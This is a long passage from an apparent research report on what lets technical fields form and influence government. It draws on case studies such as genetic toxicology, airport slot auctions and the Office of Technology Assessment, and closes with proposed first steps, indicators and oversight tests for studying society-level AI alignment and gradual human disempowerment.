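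Public purchasers are better placed to ask about influence, because they buy the systems that make or guide official decisions. Since 2020, Canada has required federal departments to complete an impact assessment before using automated decision systems. In 2025 the US government told its agencies to assess AI uses with a high impact on people's rights or safety, test them before use and monitor them afterwards. A ministry could go further and require every supplier to take part in tests that insert known errors and count how many the ministry's officials catch.

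But the ministry often wants the system to save money, and it may prefer not to know what harm the savings cause. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used crude automation rather than AI, calculated welfare debts by averaging people's yearly income over fortnights, and it wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people. In 2017 the department responsible hired the consulting firm PwC to review the scheme, at a cost of more than A$850,000. A royal commission later found that PwC had drafted a report but never delivered a final version. The department continued the scheme without one. A purchaser's audit is more useful if someone else, such as a parliament's auditor, receives the result at the same time.

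A lawsuit gives both sides a reason to pay for evidence and lets a court order a company to hand over records. Most suits concern one identifiable harm, as when parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son. Such a case can support detailed research on what happened between one user and one chatbot, but the parties often settle and keep the evidence private.

Suits against a shared supplier can cover more people. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claims that screening software used by many employers discriminates by age. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed the age claim to go ahead on behalf of applicants across the country. Workday had told the court that its software was involved in 1.1 billion rejected applications over the relevant period. Records on that scale could help show whether the same people are rejected everywhere they apply, which separate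 audits of employers cannot show. American school districts have also sued social media companies for the cost of dealing with harm to their students' mental health. A district can add up effects that would be too small or uncertain for most families to take to court.

Litigation has occasionally produced research that both sides agreed to trust. Residents near a DuPont plant in West Virginia sued over C8, a chemical that had entered their drinking water. Under a settlement approved in 2005, the two sides jointly chose three epidemiologists and agreed to accept their conclusions about which diseases the chemical probably caused. About 69,000 people gave health information, and most also gave blood samples. By 2012 the panel had found probable links with six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. In the residents' cases, DuPont could no longer dispute that C8 could cause those diseases,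 but each person still had to prove that it had caused their own illness.

An AI company might accept a similar panel if it faced enough claims with a common cause. The residents could sue together because they had drunk from identifiable water supplies and the chemical remained in their blood. People who think AI has reduced their say in public life would first have to show a court what they had lost and which company was responsible.

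## Whether these conditions explain success: cases where some were missing

Laws, agencies, records, funders and clients all appear in the histories of epidemiology, environmental science and market design, but all three fields succeeded, and studying only successes can mislead. Suppose 30 groups of researchers tried to found a field around a social goal, 20 with a government agency's backing and ten without. Four of the 20 succeeded, and so did two of the ten. The success rate is 20 percent either way, so the agencies made no difference. But a historian who studied only the six successes would find agencies behind four of them and would probably conclude that agencies help.

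Hindsight makes it harder to judge whether these conditions explain success. Someone who knows that a field succeeded will look hard for a law or client that helped it, and will usually find one in a country with as many laws and agencies as the United States. A field's success can also help create these conditions. The EPA hired chemists and ecologists partly because their fields had already produced knowledge it could use.

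### Scientists who organise for change

A rival explanation puts the scientists first. The sociologists Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, argue that new fields grow in much the same way as social movements. Researchers who want to change what their colleagues study band together, meet resistance and try to overcome it. The theory has four propositions:

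1. A movement is more likely to begin when prominent researchers are unhappy with the main direction of their discipline.
2. It is more likely to succeed when its members can get key resources, such as jobs and research money.
3. It is more likely to succeed when they have places to meet and recruit others, such as laboratories, conferences and university departments.
4. Its success depends on presenting its ideas in a way that fits the concerns of people already in the discipline.

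The two explanations overlap because agencies, funders and clients provide jobs and money, but they differ on who starts the process. If institutions matter most, a law or a client creates a demand for answers, often for reasons unrelated to research, and researchers respond to it. Frickel and Gross expect researchers to organise first and then look for support. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2014), *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Frickel said that ideas win because their champions build networks and alliances, and that scientists are largely mistaken to believe that the best new ideas drive science.

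The older fields offer examples of both. The British Association lobbied for the English registers to record causes of death, and Alexander Langmuir used the fear of biological warfare to get money for training epidemiologists. Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson, by contrast, started working on spectrum auctions because a telephone company hired them.

Frickel and Gross looked at failed movements as well as successful ones, which gives them some protection against the error of studying only successes. They still offered their propositions as a starting point, and Frickel told Muehlhauser that case studies do not produce general knowledge, because each concentrates on the details of one case. He wanted studies that compared disciplines and countries, and a record of when new movements appear, but had not worked out how to identify them systematically. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements*, an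 essay on the blog Understanding Society, objects that the theory lists favourable conditions without explaining in much detail how they produce their effects, an objection that could also be made to a list of five institutional conditions.

A single case can still show that a condition isn't necessary or isn't sufficient. For example, a law isn't necessary if even one field formed without one, and it isn't sufficient if even one effort failed despite having one. Each of the next four cases lacked at least one of the five conditions.

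### Genetic toxicology and a law that did not require its tests

Genetic toxicology is the study of how chemicals and other agents damage genes. It grew out of research on radiation. In the 1960s some geneticists began to worry that chemicals in food, medicines and pesticides might be causing mutations too, and that nobody was checking. Many of them worked at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which the US government had built for the atomic bomb project. In 1969 they and their colleagues founded the Environmental Mutagen Society, and an information centre at Oak Ridge started compiling published results on which chemicals cause mutations.

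Frickel told this story in a 2004 book, *Chemical Consequences*. Allen's (2005) review describes how a handful of biologists built a field with its own societies, journals, conferences and courses. At first they told officials and the public that chemicals threatened the genes of future generations. Gradually they talked less about the gene pool and more about cancer, which worried people more. This fits the theory's fourth proposition well, and Oak Ridge fits the third. But Frickel had finished his book before he and Gross published the theory, so the case can illustrate the theory but not test it independently.

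The field also had a cheap test for whether a chemical causes mutations. In the early 1970s Bruce Ames, a biochemist at Berkeley, bred strains of bacteria that could not make histidine, a nutrient they need. On a plate with very little histidine, these bacteria hardly grow unless a mutation restores their ability to make it. A researcher adds the suspect chemical, along with an extract of rat liver to imitate what the body does to it, and counts the colonies that grow. If there are clearly more than on an untreated plate, the chemical causes mutations. Ames gave the strains away to anyone who asked.

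Environmental Law Reporter's *From Microbes to Men* (1976) put the price of an Ames test at $500 to $1,200. The standard animal test for cancer took two years and cost up to $200,000. With about 60,000 chemicals on the market, screening them all was realistic only with the cheaper test, as supporters of the Toxic Substances Control Act told Congress. President Ford signed the Act in October 1976. By then 75 companies were using Ames's bacteria, and commercial laboratories were expanding to meet the demand they expected from the law.

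The demand for chemical testing never came, and *To Test or Not to Test* (Creager, 2021) traces how the legal requirement for it disappeared. The first draft of the bill, from December 1970, would have made companies test new chemicals before selling them. Commerce Department lawyers removed this requirement before the bill reached Congress. The Senate put it back, the House left it out, and the bill failed twice because they disagreed. After a pesticide called Kepone poisoned dozens of workers at a Virginia factory, Congress wanted a law quickly, and industry helped write the version that passed.

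Under this version, a company had to notify the EPA 90 days before making a new chemical and hand over any safety data it had, but it did not have to generate new data. To order tests on a chemical already on the market, the EPA had to issue a formal rule, which could take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It issued such rules for only 200 chemicals between 1976 and 2009.

The Act discouraged testing. Environmental Law Reporter had argued that a positive Ames result would be enough for the EPA to demand more thorough tests, and expected this to make the law work. But it could also give companies a reason to avoid the Ames test. If a company ran a $1,000 test and the result was positive, it might have to pay for a $200,000 one, whereas if it ran no test it had nothing to report. In 1983 an analyst from the Office of Technology Assessment told the Senate that only 17 percent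 of notices for new chemicals included data on mutations, and that he did not think cost was the reason.

By contrast, the Food and Drug Administration expects drug companies to show that their products are safe, so they routinely test whether a compound causes mutations and usually drop it if it does. Creager cites a finding that 7 percent of marketed drugs test positive for mutations, compared with 20 percent of commercial chemicals. Screening probably explains much of the gap, but some of it may exist because manufacturers often want industrial chemicals to be reactive and rarely want that in drugs.

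Scientists applied the same test in the same decade under two kinds of law, which is about as close to a controlled comparison as the history of a field is likely to get. Results became routine only where the seller had to provide them. A mandate can be worse than none if it lets people benefit from not knowing the results.

Genetic toxicology survived its disappointment. Between 1970 and 2010 researchers published more than 10,000 papers that used the Ames test. In 1975 Ames and his co-workers reported that the test agreed with animal cancer tests about 90 percent of the time, but in 1986 Raymond Tennant and ten co-authors found agreement of only 60 to 70 percent. A group of specialists that can correct its own most famous result is reasonably called a technical field. The field had formed before Congress passed the Act, with money from federal laboratories and a shared store of data. The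 rules on drugs and pesticides later gave its members steady work.

### Airport slots and the auctions that never happened

A slot is permission to land or take off at a busy airport at a particular time. From 1969 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limited flights at the most crowded American airports, and committees of airlines shared out the slots by unanimous agreement. Reaching agreement became much harder after 1978, when Congress deregulated the industry and new airlines wanted the same popular hours as the established ones.

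The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airlines, hired three economists at the California Institute of Technology to study the problem. They examined the committees and the alternatives. Their report, *Alternative Methods of Allocating Airport Slots* (Grether, Isaac and Plott, 1979), recommended auctions followed by a market in which airlines could trade the slots they had won. Their second choice was a lottery followed by trading. *Allocating Airport Slots* (Svorenčík, 2017) treats their work as an early application of experimental economics.

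Auction methods were ready for airport slots before they were ready for radio licences. An airline that wins a departure slot in New York also needs an arrival slot elsewhere, and if it bids for them separately it may win only one. In 1982 Stephen Rassenti, Vernon Smith and Robert Bulfin designed an auction that addressed this exposure problem by letting airlines bid for packages of slots. They tested it in a laboratory with people who were paid according to how well they traded. The FCC's advisers faced the same problem with radio licences 12 years later. Charles Plott, who co-wrote the 1979 report, worked at the institute that later tested the FCC's designs.

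The Civil Aeronautics Board closed at the start of 1985, so the economists lost the client that had asked for their advice. In 1986 the government began to let airlines buy and sell slots at four airports, as the economists had recommended. But instead of holding the auction they had also recommended, it first gave nearly all the slots to the airlines already using them and assigned a small share by lottery.

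The FAA tried again in 2008, planning slot auctions at the three main New York airports. It had no law like the one that told the FCC to auction spectrum, so it argued that slots were its property and that it could lease them. *Federal Aviation Administration* (2008), a legal opinion from Congress's auditor, GAO, rejected this argument. GAO noted that the FAA had never made the claim in nearly 40 years of regulating airspace, and that Congress had barred it from charging new user fees since 1998.

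The FAA published its final rules ten days later anyway. Almost all airlines opposed them, as did the authority that runs the airports, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Airline Slot Auction Rules and Related Litigation Head Toward Termination* (2009). The firm expected auctions to reduce flights to smaller towns, because an airline could earn more from a slot by flying to a large city. An appeals court suspended the rules in December 2008, and the FAA withdrew them in October 2009, as Aviation & Airport Development Law's *It is official the FAA rescinds slot auction rule* (2009) reports.

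China did auction slots at Guangzhou in December 2015. Officials hoped the auction would help small private airlines, but Airwise's *State-Owned Carriers Sweep China Airport Slot Auction* (2015) reports that the country's four largest airlines and their affiliates won all nine slots sold. The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, called the trial a worrying precedent, according to Aviation Week's *China gambles on slot auctions*. In September 2026 the airports' trade association complained that the world still allocates slots under a system more than 50 years old (TTR Weekly's *ACI World challenges airport slot system*, 2026).

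The FCC had explicit authority to auction spectrum and a deadline for doing it, while the FAA had neither for slots. But the FCC was mostly selling new licences, which telephone companies were eager to buy. A slot auction would have charged airlines for something they already had for nothing, so they had every reason to keep a law authorizing one from passing. The lack of a law may therefore have resulted from their opposition, and two cases aren't enough to show whether the law or the industry's position made the difference.

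Market design as a field lost little, because its members had spectrum, hospitals and schools to work on, and the idea of bidding for packages came back in later spectrum auctions.

### Social indicators without a council

Researchers on social indicators depended more on a single bill. In the mid-1960s American officials had monthly figures on production and unemployment but no comparable record of health, crime or education. A group of sociologists proposed to create one. The encyclopedia article *Social Indicators* names Otis Dudley Duncan and Eleanor Sheldon among the group's leaders. Several of the leaders had studied under William Ogburn, who had tried to measure social change a generation earlier. In 1969 Duncan wrote that there was now a social indicators movement.

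The government seemed interested. A panel led by the sociologist Daniel Bell and William Gorham, a health department official, prepared reports in seven areas. Resources for the Future's *Beyond GNP* lists the areas, including "participation in the organized life of the society". Gradual disempowerment would reduce something close to this.

Senator Walter Mondale wanted to make this permanent. A 1946 law had given the president a Council of Economic Advisers and required a yearly economic report. Mondale proposed a matching Council of Social Advisers, with three members and a yearly social report. According to Solovey (2024), the council would have collected data, analysed trends and judged whether government programmes worked. The first bill, in 1967, never left committee. Mondale wrote in *Social Advisers, Social Accounting, and the Presidency* that the Senate passed a second version in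 September 1970 but the House did not act on it. The Senate approved the council again in 1972, but the bill never became law.

The social indicators movement had money, data and talent, but no official had to use its results. The National Science Foundation began supporting a research centre in Washington in 1972, but the centre closed in 1983. The government published three large volumes of social statistics, in 1973, 1976 and 1980, and then stopped.

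A good deal survived, though. The General Social Survey, which began in 1972, still collects data on Americans' lives and opinions. The journal *Social Indicators Research* has appeared since 1974, and researchers on quality of life have had an international society since 1995. They share methods and can review one another's work, so a field did form, with funders and surveys but without a mandate or a regular client. It lacks the position in government that Mondale wanted for it. In Britain, the official statisticians published a yearly volume, *Social Trends*, for about 40 years, so a willing agency can do part of the job without a special law.

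The council might not have changed much, because nobody would have had to act on its reports. Critics at the time said that the Council of Economic Advisers could hire some sociologists instead. Economists also had an easier task, because they could add up steel, haircuts and rent in dollars. There is no agreed way to weigh burglaries against years of schooling, so a president could have received a social report every January and still not known whether the country was better off.

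The effort of the 1960s followed earlier ones. Cobb and Rixford's *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* includes an earlier movement for community indicators and *Recent Social Trends*, which Ogburn directed for President Hoover. Enthusiasm for measuring society has come and gone more than once, which makes it less likely that one lost vote explains the outcome.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

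Congress did pass a law for technology assessment, the attempt to work out a new technology's effects on society before they occur. The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to advise Congress. Its board had six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment* credits it with nearly 750 assessments and related papers, on subjects from energy to medicine. An OTA analyst's testimony on the missing chemical tests is a fair example of its work.

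The Office of Technology Assessment had one client, Congress, which was also its employer and funder. The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized* explains that every project answered a request from a congressional committee, although the public received the finished report at the same time as the committee.

In 1994 the Republicans won both houses of Congress after promising a smaller government. AIP's *On the Edge* (1995) reports that Connie Mack, the senator in charge of Congress's own budget, intended to end funding for the Office of Technology Assessment. The office had 190 employees and a budget of about $22 million. That was less than 1 percent of what Congress spent on itself, according to AIP's *Pessimistic Outlook for Office of Technology Assessment* (1995), but Senate leaders wanted to save $200 million, and closing the office would supply about a tenth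 of that.

Supporters came fairly close to saving the Office of Technology Assessment, or at least its work. The House voted to move the work to the Congressional Research Service with $15 million, and the Senate voted 54 to 45 against keeping the office open. Negotiators from the two houses then agreed to close it, as COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995) reports. Some Republicans had argued that other congressional staff could do its work. The office's own *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* notes that opponents had raised much the same concerns before the office existed.

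New administrations have repeatedly dismissed the air pollution advisers on CASAC, but they have always had to appoint others because the Clean Air Act requires a committee. Congress, by contrast, could do without the OTA immediately, because no decision had to wait for its reports and nobody could sue if it didn't produce them. The 1972 law that created the OTA is still in force, but Congress no longer funds the office.

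The Government Accountability Office (GAO) later took up some of the work of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Sargent (2020), in *The Office of Technology Assessment*, counts 16 technology assessments by GAO between 2002 and 2019. In 2019, GAO set up a science and technology team, which it planned to expand from 49 analysts to 140. Attempts to revive OTA itself have failed so far. Capitol Hill Citizen (2025) reports that 34 House Democrats asked for $6 million in May 2025 to restart it.

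European parliaments copied the American office in the 1980s, and most of their versions lasted longer than it did. They differ from it in who runs them and who funds them. The Dutch one, now called the Rathenau Institute, belongs to the national academy of sciences and is funded by the education ministry. Since 1990, the German parliament has hired a research institute in Karlsruhe that also has many other projects. Britain's office started on private donations in 1989, before Parliament agreed to fund it.

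Not all of the European offices lasted. The Flemish parliament closed its institute in 2012. Denmark's Board of Technology, known for panels of ordinary citizens who questioned experts and wrote recommendations, lost its government funding at about the same time. It became a private foundation and survived, largely because it could sell its work to others, including the European Union, whereas the American office had no other buyers.

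The European offices have met as a network since 1990, so an analyst in Berlin or The Hague has colleagues elsewhere who know the methods and can criticise the work. After 1995, most of the OTA's former staff went into different jobs. Having several clients looks like the best explanation for the difference, but there are others. Most of the European offices were much smaller and so less tempting to cut, and none of their parliaments went through an upheaval quite like the one in the US Congress in 1994.

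### Which conditions look necessary

The table sets out what each case had.

| Case | Law | Agency | Shared data | Funders | Clients | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic toxicology | Strong for drugs and pesticides, weak for other chemicals | Yes | Yes | Federal laboratories | Drug and pesticide makers | A lasting field, but little testing of ordinary chemicals |
| Airport slots, US | No authority to hold auctions | Yes, but without the power to act | Partly | Yes | One, which closed | Tested methods, no auctions |
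| Social indicators, US | None | None | Yes | Yes | None that lasted | A research field without an official role |
| Technology assessment, US | Yes, but nobody had to use the results | Yes, until 1995 | Little of its own | Congress only | Congress only | Closed, later partly replaced |
| Technology assessment, Europe | In some countries | Yes | Little of its own | Several kinds | Often more than one | Mostly survived |

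These cases suggest that a field doesn't need all five conditions. Genetic toxicology formed before the law that was supposed to create demand for its work, and social indicators research managed without a mandate or a regular client. Both had shared data and years of funding, which seem the most likely of the conditions to be necessary at the start. This remains uncertain because the table includes no case in which researchers lacked funding, and such attempts leave few traces to study.

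For results to be used, somebody must have both the power to act on them and a reason to want them. The drug rules supplied both, but the Toxic Substances Control Act did not. The FAA had a reason to want results but lacked the power to act on them, while Congress had the power to use the OTA's reports but was free to ignore them. A law can bring the two together, and so can a client with a serious problem. Although no law required it to, the organisation that matches young doctors with hospitals adopted a new algorithm in 1997 because its users had stopped trusting the old one.

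Laws, agencies and clients can often replace one another as sources of demand for a field's work. Money from a funder doesn't seem able to replace them. The National Science Foundation could pay for research on social indicators but could not give a president a reason to read it. Relying on a single supporter of any kind is also dangerous. The Office of Technology Assessment closed in 1995 after Congress, its only client, stopped funding it.

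These cases give fairly good support to the rival theory that fields form because scientists organise. Organised scientists built genetic toxicology, and the institutions came afterwards. Scientists also organised around social indicators, with prominent leaders, a research centre and a message that suited the times, but they did not get what they wanted from government. Organisation may explain why a field forms better than it explains whether the field influences government.

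Timing is another possible explanation, but it could only explain why so many efforts began together, not why they ended so differently. The Environmental Mutagen Society, the EPA, the OTA and the centre for social indicators all date from 1969 to 1972, as do the first research centres in bioethics. Frickel suspects that new fields come in waves, as protests do, and American politics in those years was unusually favourable to people who promised to foresee harm.

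The difficulty of the problem is harder to rule out as an explanation. Bacteriologists could get a result from a culture plate in two days, and cholera investigators could link each death to an address. Researchers on social indicators had no agreed measure of whether a society was doing well, and the OTA had to forecast effects that might take decades to appear. In these cases, fields with clearer questions also tended to get firmer laws and steadier clients, perhaps because legislators and companies prefer to pay for answers they expect to get. If so, some of the success credited to institutions came from their choice of easier problems.

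## What field-builders could supply first for society-level AI alignment

A foundation that wants society-level alignment to become a technical field cannot supply a law, an agency, records, funding and clients all at once. The three older fields did not acquire these conditions in the same order, so the foundation cannot use their histories to decide which to supply first.

| Condition | Epidemiology | Environmental science | Market design |
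|---|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | 1836, Registration Act | 1969–70, NEPA and the Clean Air Act | 1993, spectrum auction law |
| Dedicated agency | 1837, General Register Office | 1970, EPA | 1993, FCC takes on auctions |
| Data infrastructure | 1837, death registers | 1958, continuous carbon dioxide readings at Mauna Loa, Hawaii | 1994, FCC auction bids |
| Funders | 1916, Rockefeller Foundation | 1955, federal money for air pollution research | By 1962, Office of Naval Research |
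| Paying clients | 1935, US state health departments with federal grants | 1971, agencies that needed impact statements able to survive in court | By 1979, Civil Aeronautics Board |

Epidemiology got its law, agency and registers within about a year, but had no large private funder for nearly 80 years after that. Environmental science had research money and measurements before its main laws. Market design began with theory partly funded by the US military, gained a client 17 years later and got its law 14 years after that. Other dates are defensible. For example, the organisation that matches new American doctors with hospitals has collected preference lists since 1952, so market design arguably had data first, although outside economists had no regular access to the lists.

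The gap between meeting the first condition and the last was 99 years in epidemiology, 16 in environmental science and 32 in market design. A private field-builder cannot pass a law, but two of the three fields did useful work before they had one. A sensible first choice depends on which condition a field-builder can supply soonest and which of the others that would bring closer.

### What worked for earlier field-builders

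Coefficient Giving wanted to know how to help the study of AI risk grow, so Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, looked at earlier attempts to build fields and movements. He concluded that funders have already tried most of the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres, and that these often work.

Bioethics is the case he studied most closely. In the 1960s, heart transplants and research scandals raised moral questions that American medical organisations largely left to each doctor's judgement. Theologians, philosophers and lawyers began to work on these questions full-time. The Hastings Center opened in 1969 with money from the Rockefeller Foundation and others. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics opened in 1971, and within three years it had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students.

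When government commissions and courts needed advice in the 1970s and 1980s, bioethicists had already done enough work to count as the experts. They influenced early laws and rulings and also took over teaching. None of the 94 American medical schools that answered a 1972 survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84 percent of schools did. Instructors needed a textbook, and a Kennedy Institute scholar had already co-written one. Muehlhauser thinks $10–20 million from philanthropists and other early funders probably played a major part in this.

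Preparation helped American bioethicists partly because no other profession had claimed medical ethics. In Europe, medical societies kept their authority over the subject, and bioethicists had much less influence. The AI questions that most resemble American medical ethics in 1970 are therefore those no profession has claimed, such as whether officials still exercise judgement when software drafts their decisions. AI's effects on jobs are a weaker match because economists already study them.

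Taiwan is a more recent example of methods being ready when they were needed. Protesters occupied its parliament in 2014 over a trade deal with China. Weyl and colleagues describe how volunteer programmers helped defuse the crisis with software tools that a public consultation platform later used. One tool, Pol.is, groups people by opinion and finds statements that have support across the groups. The government urgently needed to consult the public and could use tools that already existed. A new digital ministry later made the practice official.

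Some field-builders trained the people who would use research as well as those who would produce it. Henry Manne, a law professor, ran economics seminars for American judges, and by 1990 about 40 percent of federal judges had attended one. The John A. Hartford Foundation, which had made $451 million in grants for geriatric medicine by 2012, worked with grantees to get questions about older patients into medical licensing exams, which gave medical schools a reason to teach geriatrics. A field-builder in AI could teach auditors, judges and procurement officers to recognise a sound test of human oversight.

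Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology grew slowly. Cryonics is the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, and molecular nanotechnology is a proposal for tiny machines that would build things atom by atom. Advocates of both sought popular attention before they had done much technical work, and disparaged the scientists whose help they needed most. According to a history by a cryonics supporter, cryobiologists responded by blocking cryonicists from joining their professional society. Chemists were similarly hostile to advocates of molecular nanotechnology, whose ideas had little place in the US government's nanotechnology programme when it began.

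Muehlhauser cautions that doubts about whether the technologies could work might fully explain the slow growth. He chose cases partly because good sources existed, studied most of them quickly, and describes his conclusions as impressions. Most of the cases are successes, so they can show that a method is compatible with success but not how often it fails.

### Six possible first steps

The costs and lead times below are rough estimates for a small first version of each step.

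| First step | Cost | Lead time | Can a private body supply it? | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed indicators and a pilot dataset | $0.5–2 million a year | 6–18 months | Yes | Comparisons over time, and problems that outsiders can work on |
| A willing client with one real decision | $0.2–1 million | 6–12 months | Yes, if a public body or company agrees | A deadline, access to records, and evidence that results are useful |
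| Draft methods for a future law | $0.3–1 million | 1–2 years | Yes | A quick start if a legislature acts |
| Secondments into government | $150,000–250,000 per person a year | 3–12 months | Partly, since the government must accept the person | Officials who can commission and judge research |
| An independent data-access body | $5–15 million a year | 2–4 years | Partly, since it needs companies' consent or a legal right | Repeated studies that no company controls |
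| Advance purchase commitments | $5 million or more, due on delivery | 1–3 years | Yes | Suppliers willing to invest before they have a buyer |

The best first step is probably to supply indicators and a client together. Researchers on social indicators had data but no regular client, and American presidents could ignore their results. If clients don't share indicators, each may get a useful answer, but nobody can compare the answers.

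*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, confirms that no widely accepted indicators exist. It proposes measuring the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them. A coalition is decisive if its members can determine the outcome of a decision when they agree, and minimal if losing any member would end that power.

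Suppose three officials decide housing appeals by majority vote. Any two of them can settle a case, so there are three minimal coalitions. The city then adds an AI system with two votes, while each official keeps one, so a decision needs three votes out of five. Now the system and any one official can settle a case, but the officials can overrule the system only if all three agree. Three of the four minimal coalitions include the AI. If the system had four votes out of seven, it would decide every case alone. Moon and Boudreaux treat this as the end state of lost agency, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice.

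Their model also covers an AI system that has no vote but controls which options officials see. However, a measure based on formal voting rules would count an official who signs everything as a full participant. Sharma and colleagues raise the related problem that teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone even though the teams' work no longer reflects human values. A count of how many people still have jobs would not detect this. A pilot should therefore map who can decide and test whether they use their judgement.

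In an invented example, a city must decide whether to buy an AI system that drafts decisions on emergency housing. At present, junior staff write the drafts and senior officials check them. Testers insert 400 drafts with known errors, as in the earlier welfare example, and the officials catch 60 percent. The AI system then writes the drafts for a three-month trial. Testers insert another 400 errors of similar difficulty, and this time the officials catch 45 percent. The fall of 15 percentage points has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 100 errors in each round, the margin would be about 14 points, and the city could hardly tell a serious decline from chance.

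Before the trial, the city would agree on how large a fall would stop the purchase and promise to publish the result. A second city could then run the same test, and the two cities' results would begin a dataset.

Field-builders could prepare draft methods next, because these take few resources and the chance to use them may arrive suddenly. They could include model wording for a law on cumulative effects, a sampling plan for audits, and a procedure for setting thresholds. The work may be wasted if no law follows. Genetic toxicologists learned that even a cheap, tested method can go unused when the law does not require it.

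Secondments are useful because they can give an agency staff who understand a technical subject well enough to judge proposals. The FCC could recognise a better auction design than its own because an economist on its staff understood the subject. In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets universities and some non-profits lend staff to federal agencies, usually for up to two years. But society-level AI alignment has few established methods for a seconded expert to bring, so the first placements would mostly teach researchers what agencies need.

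A data-access body would do more for the field than any other step on the list, but it is a hard first step. Vehicle makers agreed to share the cost of the Health Effects Institute because they faced a regulator with power over exhaust emissions. AI companies face little comparable pressure to share data on society-wide effects. A field-builder could draft the access agreements now and try them with one company or ministry.

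Advance purchase commitments need a precise description of the product. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to help buy pneumococcal vaccines for poorer countries, and they could specify which vaccines would qualify. Nobody can yet specify a test of human influence that precisely, so a commitment made today might pay for whatever is easiest to deliver.

A shortage of interested researchers is probably not the main obstacle. The British government's Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions for its first round and chose 60 projects, according to the UK AISI. The £27 million from the project's partners was for AI alignment in general, and a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. Still, the number of applications suggests that a well-funded call on society-level questions would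 attract applicants.

### Indexes and surveys so far

Work on a disempowerment index has produced more plans than data. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that one of his co-authors was trying with others to build a Gradual Disempowerment Index. That co-author runs Metaculus, a forecasting platform. In July 2026 Metaculus listed indexes on the spread of AI, readiness for human-level AI and threats to American democracy, but none on disempowerment.

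Duvenaud explained why such an index is hard to build. To show that a group has lost influence, researchers have to define what the group wants and work out what would have happened if it had wanted something else, and they can't do either with employment figures.

The democracy index shows how forecasters might avoid part of the problem. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, selected 39 indicators in six areas, according to Metaculus' *U.S. Democracy Threat Index*. Metaculus then offered $10,000 in prizes for accurate forecasts. Forecasters gave a 3.5 percent chance that a party would keep an opponent off the ballot in a state election in 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*. The index rises when such events look more likely.

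A disempowerment index could work the same way for events that anyone can check, such as a legislature allowing an AI system to issue binding decisions without appeal. Slow changes are harder to put into a question with a deadline. Because the index would measure what forecasters expect, it would need separate data on what has already happened.

Duvenaud is helping to develop a way to test long-range forecasting methods without waiting ten years for the answer. He and several colleagues are trying to train a language model only on text written before a chosen year, such as 1930. They could ask it how likely various headlines from 1940 were, see which ways of asking produced good forecasts, and then use them to ask a current model about the 2030s.

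In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues want to measure how much power different groups have over the development and use of AI. A handbook from the OECD and the European Commission's research centre lists ten steps for building this type of index, and the paper concentrates on the first, a theoretical framework. The later steps include choosing data, weighting each measure, and checking how much the ranking depends on those weights.

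The Global Pulse survey already collects data in many countries and repeats its questions every two months (Jackson, *Introducing the Global Pulse Indicators*). The questions cover whether people notice AI replacing workers, whether employers expect them to use it, and whether AI agents act for them without oversight. Respondents ranked chatbots second only to family doctors for acting in their best interests, ahead of elected representatives and faith leaders. Only 29 percent said no when asked directly whether they trusted AI more than their elected representatives. Respondents also trusted chatbots more than the companies that build them.

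These are useful signs of a shift in trust, and repeating the questions can track the shift over time. But people can report only what they notice, and Jackson acknowledges that AI may be hidden deep inside institutions, where a survey would not detect a loss of official judgement.

### The Meaning Alignment Institute

The Meaning Alignment Institute, a small non-profit, has the most explicit plan for building a field. In July 2025, its *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment* announced a research programme with more than 30 researchers. The plan is to take each idea from a new technique to a working prototype, then to tests and proofs, and finally to a policy paper. The institute argues that a lack of technical work is the main limit on policy. Its organisers hoped to publish 12 to 15 papers in 2025.

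Edelman and colleagues supply the programme's theory. They argue that a ranking of options cannot distinguish a lasting value from an addiction or social pressure, and that a written principle such as "be helpful" leaves too much open to interpretation. They propose "thick models of value", which record what a value is for and how it relates to other values.

One method uses a language model to interview people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. People describe what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply, rather than which outcome they prefer. Those who disagree about abortion may both say they would look for kind or supportive words. The Institute tried the method with 500 Americans in 2023, and about 89 percent said they felt well represented by the process. This is encouraging, but it does not show that an AI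 system trained on the results would behave better.

The Meaning Alignment Institute also wants to test "market intermediaries", which would pool consumers and pay suppliers according to how much people benefit. Its *Market Intermediaries* planned a pilot with 200 people for summer 2025, and that August the Institute was looking for people to test a social app for the research. Its *Meaning Economy Proposal* asked for $195,000 for market experiments. The Institute's main list of posts, which runs to February 2026, includes no results from the pilot.

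So far, the programme has a theory, a network and one promising trial of a method. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. The group working on these ideas is small, and the Kennedy Institute alone had more full-time scholars in 1974. Shallow Review's *Aligning to context* estimates that the equivalent of about five people work full-time on aligning AI to human practices and institutions. Its *Aligning what?* estimates five to ten for a related category, aligning institutions and economic systems. The categories overlap, so the total may be lower than their sum.

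One client might help the Institute more than another position paper would. For example, a city might have to decide what its benefits assistant should do when a claimant's interests conflict. It could compare the Institute's interviews with an ordinary survey to see which gave staff instructions they could apply.

### Whether existing disciplines could do the work

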